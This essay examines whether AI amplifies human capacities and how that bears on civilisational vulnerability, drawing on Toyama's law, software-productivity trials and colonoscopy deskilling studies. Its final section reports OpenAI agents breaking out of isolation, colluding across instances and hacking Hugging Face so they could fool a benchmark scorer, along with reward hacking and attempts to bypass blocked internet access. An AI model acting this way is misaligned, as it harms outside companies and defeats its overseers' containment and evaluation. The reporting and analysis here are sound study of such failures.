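# Does AI amplify human capacities, and does that make civilisation more or less vulnerable?

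## What do "amplifier" and "civilisational vulnerability" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as writing, planning, diagnosing or programming. Many people who build or study these systems describe them as amplifiers. On this amplifier view, AI multiplies the intentions and abilities people already have and supplies no aims of its own, so it can make a careful doctor better at medicine and a fraudster more productive. Is this description true? If it is, does a civilisation whose members all gain in this way become harder or easier to wreck?

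Suppose an AI system can read a large program and find the mistakes that would let an outsider take control of it. A company that supplies software to hospitals can run the system on its own code and fix the mistakes it finds. If the code is public, a criminal group can run the same system on it and use the same mistakes to lock a hospital out of its patient records. The outcome depends on who finds the mistakes first and how long they take to fix. Such a tool is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm.

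### Amplifying thought, 1956 to 1962

The idea that a machine could amplify thought is about as old as AI itself. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that a workman of the time could command about a thousand horsepower with machines, while his own body supplied about a tenth of one. He calculated that amplifying intellect by the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million.

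Critics objected that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, so it can never do more than the designer could. Ashby answered with the example of a stoker, who uses a little energy to lift coal into a furnace, where the burning coal releases enough energy to power a whole factory. Ashby thought a small selection could set off a larger one in the same way, and that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. If he chooses between two plumbers, he makes a selection worth one bit, which halves the possibilities once. His secretary then finds that plumber's number in a directory of 50,000, a selection worth 15.6 bits.

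Ashby wanted to apply this to whole societies. People would name the conditions they wanted (fewer than 100,000 unemployed, say, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family), and the machine would search for a form of social organisation that met them. Krippendorff, defining Ashby's term, notes that the designer need not know the full range of alternatives from which the machine picks. So even the original intelligence amplifier let its owners set the goal but left them largely ignorant of the means, and a society could reach its target for violent crime by methods its citizens would hate. Ashby offered the device as a remedy for vulnerability. He wrote that "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding" and thought it was getting out of hand.

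The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had a closer partnership in mind. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting graphs or instructing an assistant how to plot them. He admitted that this was a sample of one. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers take over this clerical work while people set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years". Licklider expected machines eventually to outdo the brain at most of what it does, and thought the partnership could last anywhere from 10 to 500 years. He had also noticed that in some automated systems the remaining human operators were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

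Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, followed in 1962 with a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He described augmentation as a mixture of quicker understanding, better understanding, and solutions to problems that had seemed unsolvable. Distinguishing between these gains matters little when designing a workstation but a good deal when assessing risk.

### Toyama's law of amplification

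The best-developed modern version of the idea comes from the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who drew it from his work in India. He helped to start Microsoft's research laboratory there and spent more than five years overseeing or joining more than 50 projects that used digital technology against poverty and its effects. *Are we doomed by AI?* (Hindi, 2026) reports his judgement that the vast majority succeeded as research but had no real-world impact. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, when Toyama looked into why a few projects did make a difference, he found each time that a competent and committed organisation had run them, while dysfunctional or half-hearted organisations failed however good the technology was.

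His most detailed example is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages to speed up development. Enthusiasts called for one in each of India's 640,000 villages, and one paper suggested that telecentres could double rural incomes. There were some successes. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, recounts how one centre in south India reported saving a farmer over a hundred dollars by putting him on a video call with a university expert, whose advice rescued his okra. But most centres could not cover running costs of about $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. The customers were mostly educated young men, who played games and watched films. Centres were usually in the busy upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste villagers out. The best single predictor of success was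 having one capable, motivated person with a stake in the place.

From this Toyama drew what he later called the law of amplification: technology multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent, and cannot substitute for either where it is missing. The word "multiplies" has a precise sense here. On an additive theory, a computer gives every user the same extra benefit. On Toyama's theory the relation is closer to

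result = technology × capacity × intent,

where intent can be negative and capacity can be close to zero. Take two schools with capacities of 10 and 2, both well-meaning, and a technology that triples what each can do. They end at 30 and 6. Both have gained, and the gap between them has grown from 8 to 24. A school with no working capacity at all stays at zero, and a corrupt office gets better at corruption.

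Simple tripling leaves the ratio between the schools at five to one, but Toyama makes the stronger claim that the rich get proportionately richer. That requires a larger multiplier for those who already have more, and he gives three reasons to expect one. Wealthier people can buy and maintain better equipment, and companies design it with them in mind. They also have the education and contacts to get more out of the same equipment. Toyama's example is a researcher and a poor farmer who each have a day and an internet connection to raise money for charity. Finally, people whose efforts have seldom succeeded have less reason to spend an evening on an accounting tutorial rather than a film. Toyama blames this last difference on their circumstances, not on them.

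Others had described the same pattern. Mark Warschauer, whose research Toyama draws on, saw computers help well-run schools but fail to help, or harm, schools that were struggling with the basics. Philip Agre had argued that the internet changes nothing in politics on its own but can amplify forces already at work. The law also explains why successful pilot projects often fail at scale. Benetech's *Geek Heresy* (2016), a review of Toyama's book of that name, gives his explanation that pilots attract the best partners and staff, and expanding projects soon run out of them. Digital Green, which spreads farming advice by video, had the same problem. The World Bank's *Technophiles, beware* reprints a passage in which Toyama says the organisation's growth depended on how many groups were already giving farmers good advice, and hardly at all on how many camcorders it could buy.

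In the abstract of a talk, AAAS's *Technological Amplification in International Development*, Toyama called the law "remarkably consistent in predicting outcomes". Much of the support is retrospective, though, and it is easy to call an organisation capable after its project has worked. A proper test would rate organisations before giving them the technology. Some of the findings Toyama cites also fit the law only loosely. Cable television appears to have empowered rural women in India, and mobile phones made markets in poor countries more efficient, but neither happened because a strong institution was already there. Toyama can reply that the women and the traders already had the intent and the capacity, but a law applied this broadly risks ruling out very little. Eubanks (2011), in *If technology is not the answer what is*, raises a political objection. She agrees that new technology follows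 existing lines of inequality, but thinks Toyama's remedy relies too heavily on individual intent and virtue.

Toyama applied the law to AI in 2023, in his contribution to a written debate, Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues' *AI in Arts and Entertainment*. ChatGPT, OpenAI's text-writing system, helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat. Face recognition helps responsible police forces catch suspects and leads sloppy ones to arrest innocent people. He also used the law to predict AI's effects from the human forces it would amplify. He expected owners to replace workers with AI because they have always replaced workers with machines when they could, and he expected AI not to reduce inequality because digital technology has not done so thus far. He argued that the remedy has to come from law, culture and social norms, because the problem lies more in these human forces than in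 the technology that amplifies them.

One step in that essay is hard to reconcile with the law. Toyama argues that augmentation leads straight to replacement, because if one person with AI can do the work of ten, a company no longer needs the other nine. (This assumes the company wants no more work done than before.) He adds that AI will increasingly do everything a person can. But a machine that can do everything an illustrator can gives a publisher who cannot draw a capacity he lacks, which the 2011 paper held that technology could not do. The telecentre's computer gave an untrained villager access to agricultural knowledge if he could find, read and judge it. A system that finds, reads and judges it for him is a different kind of aid, and how far today's AI can do this needs to be measured.

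### Three effects under one word

Engelbart's mixture and Toyama's law both cover several meanings of "amplify". The word can mean that able people do more than they could before, that less able people reach a level they could not reach before, or that everything happens faster or in greater numbers without anyone becoming more skilled. A single AI system may do all three at once, but their consequences for risk are quite different.

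When AI helps already capable people and organisations do more, roughly the same ones could cause serious damage as before, but each could cause more of it. States, large companies and organised criminals gain, and so do the best defenders. Outsiders at least know roughly whom to watch. If Toyama is right that technology amplifies the more capable by a larger factor, most of the danger from AI should come from powerful institutions with bad aims, and lone amateurs should worry us less.

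Raising the abilities of less skilled people increases the number who can do a given task, including a harmful one. If one person in a million would like to kill on a large scale, 10,000 people have the skill, and skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If ten million more people gain the skill, the expected number rises to about ten. These figures are invented, and the assumption that motive and skill are unrelated is doubtful, but the arithmetic explains why Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technology could let small groups devastate civilisation by default, has drawn so much attention. Toyama illustrates amplification with a gun, which he says magnifies hurtful intent that would otherwise stay muted. But a gun also lets a frail person kill a strong one, which is hard to describe as multiplying the frail person's strength.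 Defenders may benefit too, as small clinics and town councils that could never afford a security specialist may gain something close to one.

Speed and volume amplify capacities by allowing more repetition. If an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who makes a thousand has about a 63 per cent chance. Defenders can also use repetition, checking every file or shipment where they used to check a sample. People benefit least when they have to wait for something that AI does not speed up, such as a clinical trial, a court order or a factory's annual shutdown for maintenance. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little human direction between steps. They increase volume the most, because the number of tasks under way no longer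 depends on how many people are paying attention. They are also close to Ashby's picture, in which a person supplies little more than the goal.

Researchers measure such gains as uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with AI than with other tools. A novice who completes a laboratory procedure with an AI system's help shows uplift only if the same novice, or a similar one, would have done worse with a textbook and a search engine. It also matters whose uplift a study measures, because large gains for beginners point to different dangers than large gains for experts.

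### What makes a civilisation vulnerable

Civilisational vulnerability is how likely a civilisation is to suffer damage it cannot recover from, given the hazards it faces and its means of prevention, defence and recovery. The Black Death, one of the worst disasters in history, did not cause such damage. It killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but European civilisation recovered.

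Four things determine the likelihood. The hazard is whatever could do the damage, such as a new virus or an attack on the electricity supply. Exposure is how much of what people depend on lies in its path: a virus that reaches every city by air within a month finds more exposure than one confined to a valley. Defence covers both stopping the hazard before it strikes and limiting the harm when it does, through disease surveillance, vaccines, locked laboratories or well-maintained software. Recovery is what the survivors can rebuild, and how soon, with the food, tools, knowledge and institutions they have left. As a rough sketch,

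yearly risk = chance of a serious hazard × chance that it reaches something essential × chance that defence fails × chance that recovery fails,

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already gone wrong. With made-up values of 1 in 10, 1 in 2, 1 in 5 and 1 in 100, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. Halving any one of the four halves the total, so a society that cannot make attacks rarer can still make itself safer by storing grain.

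The sketch best fits a single catastrophe large enough to do the damage by itself. In a systemic failure, by contrast, a modest fault spreads through connected systems until the whole stops working. For example, if the electricity fails, the pumps at filling stations stop, so lorries cannot deliver food or the chlorine that makes tap water safe, and the engineers who might restore the electricity cannot get to work. Systemic risk is the risk of this kind of spread. It can happen without anyone intending it, even when each organisation along the chain is well run. Strengthening every organisation separately may not reduce the risk, because the weakness lies in the connections between them. It can even increase the risk if each one saves money by giving up its spare stock and staff.

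The main protection against systemic failure is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions running and recover. A hospital with a generator, two weeks' supply of drugs and nurses who can work from paper records is more resilient than one with better software but none of these. Unlike defences built for one kind of attack, resilience also helps against hazards that nobody has predicted.

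The offence-defence balance, a term used for deliberate attacks, is how easy a given kind of attack is to carry out compared with how easy it is to defend against. No single balance covers every kind of attack. Malicious software is easy to copy, and so is the repair, but the repair has to be installed on every machine. Releasing a pathogen may take one person an afternoon, while vaccinating a country takes months and the cooperation of millions. Theorists have built formal models of how such balances shift as both sides invest more.

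### Whom, at what, and in what order

Under these definitions, the amplifier view could be entirely true without settling whether civilisation becomes safer. Suppose AI doubles the yearly chance of a serious attack and also halves the chance that defence fails. In the sketch above, the two changes cancel and the risk stays at 1 in 10,000. If AI helped only the attackers, the risk would double. If it helped attackers but also sped up recovery, for example by allowing a damaged power grid to be rebuilt in weeks instead of years, the risk might fall even though attacks became more common. Toyama observes that technology often amplifies good and bad inclinations at the same time, which is a fair description but leaves open which has the larger effect.

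Timing can determine whether AI makes civilisation more or less vulnerable, even when attackers and defenders gain equally in the end. If the attackers' gain arrives five years before the defenders', the yearly risk is 2 in 10,000 for those five years and then drops back. If the defenders' gain arrives first, the yearly risk is 0.5 in 10,000 for the same period. Both sides end up with the same tools in either case, but civilisation faces four times the risk during those five years if the attackers gain first, and the defenders' later gain can't help if civilisation fails before it arrives.

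## How much does AI add to what people can do?

Much of the best evidence comes from software, because programmers adopted AI tools early and leave dated records of nearly all their work. A programmer saves work in small bundles called commits, then opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues check before merging it into the program. Merged changes reach users in a release, a numbered version of the program. Researchers can use these records to compare how much more code programmers write with AI to how much more work they finish.

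### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the current year were using AI privately. Tools that finish a line of code as the programmer types raised commits (saved changes to code) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code while the programmer watches brought the rise to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and releases by 30 per cent.

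The gain shrank again when the software reached the public. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them, and the data are not enough to tell which. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports a similar pattern among start-ups, with more people founding companies alone but no proportional rise in high-quality companies.

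In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to merge twice as many pull requests each within twelve months, and the firm paid for AI tools without a spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then kept climbing as they continued to use it, and had roughly doubled after nine months.

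The developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so AI may not have caused all of this gain. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past and with coworkers in the same month, the gain fell to 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant, though both methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. The company was close to an ideal site for using AI, and He and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for the industry.

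The developers do not seem to have split up their work to raise the number of pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Colleagues merged 85 per cent of the proposed changes, down from 91 per cent, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would miss faults that take years to surface, and they do not show whether the additional code was useful.

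### How a faster step moves the queue

Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. AI then doubles the number written to 20. The team now finishes 12 changes a week, a gain of 20 per cent, and the other eight join a queue. After ten weeks 80 changes are waiting, which is nearly seven weeks of reviewing. If the team doubles its writing speed again, the queue grows faster but the team still finishes only 12 changes a week. To finish more, it has to find more reviewers, have them check less carefully, or hand the checking to AI as well.

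At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers can catch mistakes that would let an outsider take control of a program, and at this company they reviewed a smaller share of a much larger amount of code.

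Not every project has such a queue. In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers, changes written by AI agents merged sooner than human ones in every month. At the company, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same developer. Agents may be getting easier jobs in the other projects, and maintainers there also seem to give riskier changes more attention. The projects that skip some reviews do so for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests and 25 per cent of their bug fixes.

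Demirer and colleagues put the bottleneck into a formula. If AI multiplies the output of one step by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next step, the output of that next step grows by the factor

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next step depends on what the earlier one supplies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for human attention. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the code raises the next step's output by 21 per cent, ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it hardly any further. If σ were 1, ten times the code would more than triple the output.

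This ceiling exists only while people do the later steps and don't do more of them than before. For the same reason, a modest AI tool near the end of the chain can add more to the final result than a much more powerful one at the beginning.

### Experienced developers in randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns AI to people or tasks at random, so the results can't be explained by keener people adopting it first. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers themselves thought AI was speeding them up.

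METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and their tasks now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits the saving was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR regards both figures as unreliable and probably too low. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

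The two trials don't settle whether AI helps experts, because the results may depend on the kind of code as much as the date. In code collections that the company had started since 2022, He and colleagues found a gain of 44 per cent, compared with only 12 per cent, not statistically significant, in older ones. The developers whom AI slowed down in early 2025 were working on mature projects.

Self-reported gains are higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were a threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of respondents' work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined a claim by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded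 that, on standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled the company's research output per person. Others at METR disagree with him, but even by his estimate, research output rose much less than the amount of code.

### Who gains most?

Toyama's law of amplification predicts that technology helps the already capable most, but several well-known studies found the reverse. MIT Sloan cites a 2023 paper in which less experienced call-centre workers gained more from generative AI than their experienced colleagues. A trial of writing tasks showed the same pattern, according to He and colleagues. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) gives figures for 758 management consultants who used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. On tasks the model could handle, below-average performers improved by 43 per cent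 and stronger ones by 17 per cent.

Toyama expected the gap between strong and weak to widen, and this result contradicts his law about as directly as a single experiment can. The weaker group improved by 43 per cent and the stronger group by 17 per cent. The absolute gap therefore narrows unless the stronger group started out more than two and a half times as good (0.43 divided by 0.17), which is unlikely among consultants at one firm.

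A trial by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in which Kenyan entrepreneurs could ask an AI system for business advice, points the other way. Those in the top quarter by initial ability used it to raise their revenue by 15 per cent, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, while *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that weaker performers lost revenue and profit. The strong performers had more often acted on advice specific to their business, while the weak ones had followed generic recommendations. This supports Toyama's claim that the capable gain more, but his formula doesn't quite fit, because multiplying a small, well-meaning capacity should give a small gain, not a loss.

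The difference probably comes from how much the user has to judge. In a call centre, an AI assistant suggests a reply to a familiar problem, and a novice who passes it on may do nearly as well as an expert. An entrepreneur gets a dozen plausible suggestions and has to know which suits a particular shop. So AI can supply capacity that a person lacks, which Toyama's law rules out, but the law holds up much better where the person must choose among AI's suggestions.

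How much people gain from AI may also depend on a new skill. In a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that skill in questioning the system and checking its answers predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of that skill gained little or even did worse.

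Results among programmers are mixed on who gains most from AI. Trials at three technology companies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that less experienced developers adopted an AI assistant more readily and gained more from it. He et al. found no significant differences between ranks of engineer. Managers gained most, at about 86 per cent, apparently because people who had written little code could write it again. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do. Of these, 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach. These are people's own accounts, and METR's first trial gives reason to be cautious about such accounts. If they are even roughly right, AI increases both how much each person can do and how many people can do a given job.

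### People with AI against AI alone

Most trials compare people using AI with people working unaided, and few also test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

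A person using AI can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI system reads 90 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor reads 70 correctly. The doctor has no particular skill at spotting the system's errors, but uses their own reading instead of the system's on 20 scans. The doctor gets 14 of those right, where the system would have got 18. The system gets 72 of the other 80 right, so together they score 86, which is 16 more than the doctor alone but four fewer than the system alone. To beat the system, the doctor would have to use their own reading mainly on the kinds of scan where the system is right less than 70 per cent of the time.

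The same team's 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar shortfall of 0.23. In that analysis, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together beat the better partner by 0.46 when the human was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. The new analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but it did not establish that the division caused the improvement.

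The new analysis's exact figures deserve some caution, because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies showed the same pattern. The AI alone often did better than the AI with a person, which is a problem for the amplifier view because an amplifier with nothing to amplify should produce nothing. An organisation that cares only about accuracy or cost will have a reason to remove the person.

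### What remains when the AI is gone

If people practise less because AI does part of their work, their own abilities may decline. The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

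That is a large drop in three months, perhaps suspiciously large. The examinations were not assigned at random, so different patients or a different season could explain part of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the drop may reflect a heavier workload.

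In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. After the AI was removed, it was 36.3 per cent, which was no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' rate changed little, from 28.3 per cent before AI to 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards.

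The Norwegian trial is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). These ranges overlap, so a moderate loss of skill would fit both studies. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later work from doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors. The clearer finding in Norway is that AI improved the less experienced doctors' performance only while they were using it, though three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Such dependence matters much more when the work keeps an essential service running.

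People learning a skill may lose more from using AI than people who already have it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which developers learned Trio, a Python library none of them knew, with or without AI. The experiment was run at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so sells the kind of help being tested. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers took part, and the AI group averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, the skill people need most if their job is to check code that AI has written.

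How people used the AI seems to have mattered. The Decoder notes that the group without AI ran into more errors and apparently learned from them, and that cognitive effort was the key to learning with AI. In an experiment with logic puzzles, participants took a test without AI, practised with the option of asking AI for help, then took another test without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) links weaker progress to help that replaced people's own reasoning.

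In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked their online practice to supervised contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds for these contests admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it in place of practice. Two programmers can therefore produce the same work with AI and differ widely in what they can do without it, so an employer who looks only at output would have trouble noticing if AI were eroding their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that controlled experiments repeatedly show better immediate performance with AI and flat or reduced ability afterwards, but it does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

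### Older models, short tasks and ordinary work

Most of these measurements describe AI systems that newer ones have since replaced. The consultants used GPT-4, and METR's clearest result dates from the first half of 2025. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed papers, which adds to the delay. The estimate for experienced developers went from a loss to a probable gain within about a year, so a figure from 2023 or 2024 is a poor guide to what a person can do with AI now. The study by He and colleagues followed people into April 2026, but it could not separate the effect of better models from that of longer use.

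The tasks were also mostly short. A reply to a customer or a quiz on a new code library has a clear end, so researchers can time it. This method fails with agents that work for hours. Some developers in METR's second trial ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so METR could not tell how long each task had taken them. METR is also running out of people willing to serve in the comparison group, which is necessary for measuring uplift.

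These studies also cover programmers, consultants, doctors and shopkeepers doing legitimate jobs, and people who want to do harm may face different bottlenecks. A fraudster doesn't need a colleague to approve the code or a large audience for the app, so more of the 180 per cent gain might carry through to the final result. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials and do delicate work by hand, and those steps could hold back nearly all of the gain. Trials that put novices in a biology laboratory test this much more directly than counts of pull requests do.

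## Does AI extend human intent or act outside it?

The trials in software, business and medicine measured how well people did tasks that a person had chosen. The amplifier view assumes that people always supply the aims. This assumption can fail if an AI system does things nobody asked for, or if AI takes over so much of the work that people lose their influence over what gets done.

### The case for neutrality

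Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, calls technology "socially, morally and ethically neutral" and holds that the people who invent, introduce and regulate it determine whether it does good or harm. Much about AI fits this view. A language model does nothing until someone runs it, and the same model can help one person write to a customer and another write to a fraud victim. Courts can fine or imprison the fraudster, while punishing the software would achieve nothing. Talking about what an AI system "wants" can also give its owner an excuse for the harm it causes.

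Mekelberg does not hold this position consistently. In the same article he worries that AI could "bypass human judgment altogether", and if it can, people determine less than he claims.

An older objection is that tools favour some users and uses over others, whatever anyone intends. The American political theorist Langdon Winner made this case in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, that only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the small growers. The historian Melvin Kranzberg expressed a similar view in 1986 in the first of his laws: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral."

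AI tools are not neutral in this sense either. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, management asked only for more output, but human review also became thinner. A defender of the amplifier view can accept all this. An amplifier may work better for large farms than for small ones, and it is already part of Toyama's law that technology helps some people more than others. The harvester still did what the growers bought it to do, which was to pick tomatoes. So Winner and Kranzberg give good reasons to stop calling technology neutral, but they leave open whether AI can act on aims that no person gave it.

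### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into software using one specified flaw. The instructions ruled out any other route. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, because according to OpenAI no model had ever solved 198 of them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart then found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Two of the three investigators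 work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

The agents also divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of these. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest. None of this was in the test instructions, but OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool. It thinks the habit carried over to this setting, where it had not provided that tool.

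The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already concluded that their task had no proper solution. Within hours they had found how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked a company to get round this check, but OpenAI had not set one up, so they could have passed by submitting the answers.

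"Motive" here means the reasoning that these models write out as they work. In the fuller records, Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help other agents. This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

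This account of the agents' reasoning is less certain than the attack itself. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them about agents like itself. They also had no access to the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

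Agents also behaved this way on tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, and it tried to get onto the internet although OpenAI had blocked its access. Days later another agent, which was missing a protein file, left a message asking other agents for it.

### How far human error explains it

Many critics thought the story of rogue machines was a distraction. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm. She called for mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards and clear liability, none of which requires believing that AI is about to go rogue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that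 crediting the models with autonomy or intent lets the company escape responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

OpenAI's own report, published a month later, gave these critics more evidence. On 27 June staff had traced a monitoring alarm to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. After a more serious breach in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy it and earned a reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the research model.

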